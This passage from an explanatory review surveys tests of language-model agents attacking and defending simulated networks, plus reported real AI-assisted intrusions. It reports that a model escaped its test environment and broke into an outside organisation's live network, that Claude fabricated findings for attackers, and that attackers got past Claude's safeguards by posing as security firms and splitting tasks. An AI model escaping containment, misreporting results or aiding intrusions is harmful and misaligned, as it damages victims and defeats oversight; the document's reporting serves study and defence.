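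Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each of 40 networks, and it took at least one critical asset in 37 of them. The best system without Incalmo did so in 3. It gave Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt that the team had written with an expert at a leading LLM company. The team tested no other system without Incalmo on all 40 networks, because running every system with every model would have cost up to $270,000 and taken 937 days.

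The figure of 37 is not directly comparable with the May version's result, in which models fully succeeded in 5 of 10 networks, because the team had changed the definition of success. A network now counts if the system takes at least one asset in at least one of five trials. In May the team called that partial success or better, and models achieved it in 9 of 10 networks, so the rate rose only from 90% to 93%. The new figure is still somewhat more impressive because it comes from a single model, while the old one counted a network if any of the models succeeded there.

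Incalmo took every asset in 9 of the 40 networks and at least half the assets in 21. The unaided system never took more than 24%. The count of 9 may overstate Incalmo's success, because the team pooled the assets from all five trials. If Incalmo took half the databases in one trial and the other half in another, the network would count as a complete success. An extortionist may need only one database, but a company that wants a red team to find every gap would need a more thorough attacker.

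Incalmo's main weakness carried over to the later tests along with its strengths. The three failures happened because the planner did not scan again from inside the network, which also caused the failure in the May version.

The new layouts make memorisation even less likely, because a program had just generated them. But the team varied how the computers were connected much more than the conditions of the attack, which still included ready-made exploits and no defenders.

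### Attacks without the toolkit

By the time this version came out, newer models had begun to carry out parts of the attack without Incalmo. Anthropic has published a comparison of runs in its simulation of the Equifax breach. Sonnet 3.5, given only a command line and standard tools, searched the attacker's own machine for files, concluded that it was in a "highly restricted environment" and gave up without ever scanning the target network.

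Sonnet 4 got further in the November paper's tests, stealing data from one database. Sonnet 4.5 then succeeded in two of five trials, according to Anthropic. It scanned a web server, identified the Struts software and wrote a working exploit for the 2017 flaw without looking it up. It then found the keys to the databases and copied data out through the web server.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much Sonnet 4.5 took. In a January 2026 post, the company wrote that the model could extract all of the simulated personal information. The comparison page lists "2+ database files", compared with 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo. Both could be true if the page's figure covers only the files in a log excerpt, but it is safer to assume only that the model stole at least two databases in the two successes.

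The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Anthropic's post in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* and wrote that models were improving at these tasks "faster than I expected". He predicted "a major power shift in cybersecurity" but did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain.

The Equifax rerun is fairly weak evidence for such a large claim. Anthropic acknowledges that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced an existing exploit for a well-documented flaw, and that it made no meaningful progress on five of nine test networks without the toolkit. Still, Sonnet 3.5 had failed with the same kind of tools, so the rerun shows that a better model can do some of the work that Incalmo did.

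In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight networks from the Carnegie Mellon collection, using a general hacking framework called CAI. They hid flags on the target machines, as in a hacking contest. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags in 60-minute sessions, including all six in a small version of the Equifax network with two web servers and four databases. Singer's team had previously tried an earlier version of CAI with Sonnet 4. In one case, the model found the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped.

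The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a harder test, "The Last Ones", which is independent of Equifax and Incalmo. It is a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of how computing budgets affect test scores, the model must steal data from a protected database by combining scanning, stolen passwords, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

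In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete runs in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Because AISI counts every attempt, its figures measure reliability better than the best-of-five scores in the 2025 experiment.

Within weeks, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

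AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in these runs, about 17 times what Incalmo's most expensive trial used. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount, and it saw no plateau.

AISI's ranges also start later in the attack than the Equifax experiment did, with the attacker already inside the network. They have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which was the 2025 experiment's biggest limitation too.

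Toolkits still matter as models improve. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models against a company-style Windows network, giving them an attacking machine with no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos completed the whole attack without starting credentials. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in the overall ranking, but a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack toolkit. The Next Web reported this result under the headline *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

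Booz Allen advises the US government on cyber operations and urges it to invest more in them, so the company has an interest in alarming results. But its finding about toolkits matches that of the Carnegie Mellon experiment and extends it to Windows systems, which Singer's networks lacked.

### When the network has defenders

Singer's other open question was how Incalmo would do against modern defences. His group had already studied one kind of defence in *Perry*: deception, which uses fake computers and passwords. In the more active versions, software watches for anyone using these fakes and then restores the computer the intruder came from to a clean state.

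Singer and colleagues tested three deception strategies against Sonnet 3.7, which wrote its own commands instead of using Incalmo. It stole data in 2 of 10 trials on an undefended network and in none of 10 against each strategy. A model with a 20% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so one set of failures would be weak evidence, but three sets are harder to attribute to chance. The larger problem is that the attacker was weak even without defenses, and a model using Incalmo would have been a much tougher opponent.

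The team's tests with scripted attackers are more informative, because these attackers took everything in the Equifax-inspired environment when it had no defences. With 10 fake hosts and 50 fake passwords in place, two such attackers still took 86% and 99% of the data. The researchers then added software that recorded each computer's activity in detail, which let the defence notice when an intruder used a decoy, and the attackers' shares fell to 3% and zero. Decoys alone mostly slowed the attacker down, sometimes only slightly. One set of decoys delayed a copy of the Equifax attacker by 49%, but an attacker who already knew the network's layout by only 2.5%.

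Carnegie Mellon University said in July 2025 that the team was studying LLM agents that could detect and respond to attacks in real time, and Singer spoke of "an era of AI versus AI in cybersecurity". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have since tested an LLM defender on two of the Carnegie Mellon networks, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. The table gives the number of flags Opus captured.

| Defending agents | Small Equifax network (6 flags) | Enterprise A (30 flags) |
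|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent protecting one host | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| A separate agent on every host | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with control of all hosts | 0 | 0 |

Protecting only one of the two web servers in the Equifax network did not help much, because the attacker went in through the other, which had the same flaw. An agent with control of the whole network secured all six machines within three minutes, long before the attacker would have taken its first flag. With Opus 4.6 as the defender, this cost less than $3.

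The zeros are less decisive than they look. The defenders had administrator passwords and a full description of the network, which is realistic. But in Enterprise A they won by blocking network traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. The researchers counted captured flags and did not measure whether customers or employees could still use the servers, so a defense that shut down the whole network would have counted as a success.

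Defence was harder on a more realistic company network of about 20 hosts. Even with a 30-minute head start, an Opus 4.6 defender there slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%. Most of the researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics. The company's small model matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the two Carnegie Mellon networks, but on the more realistic network it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 hosts.

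Other tests of AI defenders also give mixed results. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) combined fixed rules for familiar threats with an LLM that pieces together evidence of unfamiliar ones. They report that the system successfully defended two test networks against attacks including password theft and several simultaneous intruders. But Security Today (2026) reported that the security vendor Simbian asked 11 models to find signs of attack in realistic activity records, and none earned a passing score. The best, Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average.

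The difference probably lies in the task. An agent can close every unnecessary route into a known network without having to pick out an intruder from a mass of ordinary activity. In 2017 Equifax failed both to close such routes and to notice the intruders, and an AI defender might have fixed the first problem more easily than the second.

AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for the same change. The evidence so far supports Singer's hope that automated defence can work, but a general estimate of how often it will work requires more such tests.

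### Attacks on real organisations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the closest real counterpart to the experiment. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

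The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks, assigned them to separate copies of Claude and tracked progress. This resembles Incalmo's design, except that LLMs did much of the hands-on work that Incalmo leaves to conventional programs. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms and presenting tasks that looked harmless on their own.

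Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The campaign was less autonomous than the Equifax experiment, in which nobody approved steps during a trial.

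Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. This is probably less of a problem for Incalmo, because it uses conventional software to record what each command found.

The campaign shows that attackers consider such systems worth using and can get into real organisations with them, which no laboratory test could establish. It is much less useful for measuring success rates, because Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude and did not describe the victims' defences.

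The Chinese campaign was under way sooner than the 6 to 12 months that Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace had forecast for states. She also expected criminals to follow, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) supports this. The company found that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by free attack frameworks that anyone can download.

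In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another breach, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These attacks on real networks support Singer's concern about speed, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical attack.

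Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Incalmo had no means of evading detection, so the 2025 experiment could not have shown agents doing this. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the operations Anthropic describes.

In July 2026, it was also disclosed that models had reached real systems during cyber evaluations. Booz Allen describes one incident in which a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into an outside organisation's live network.
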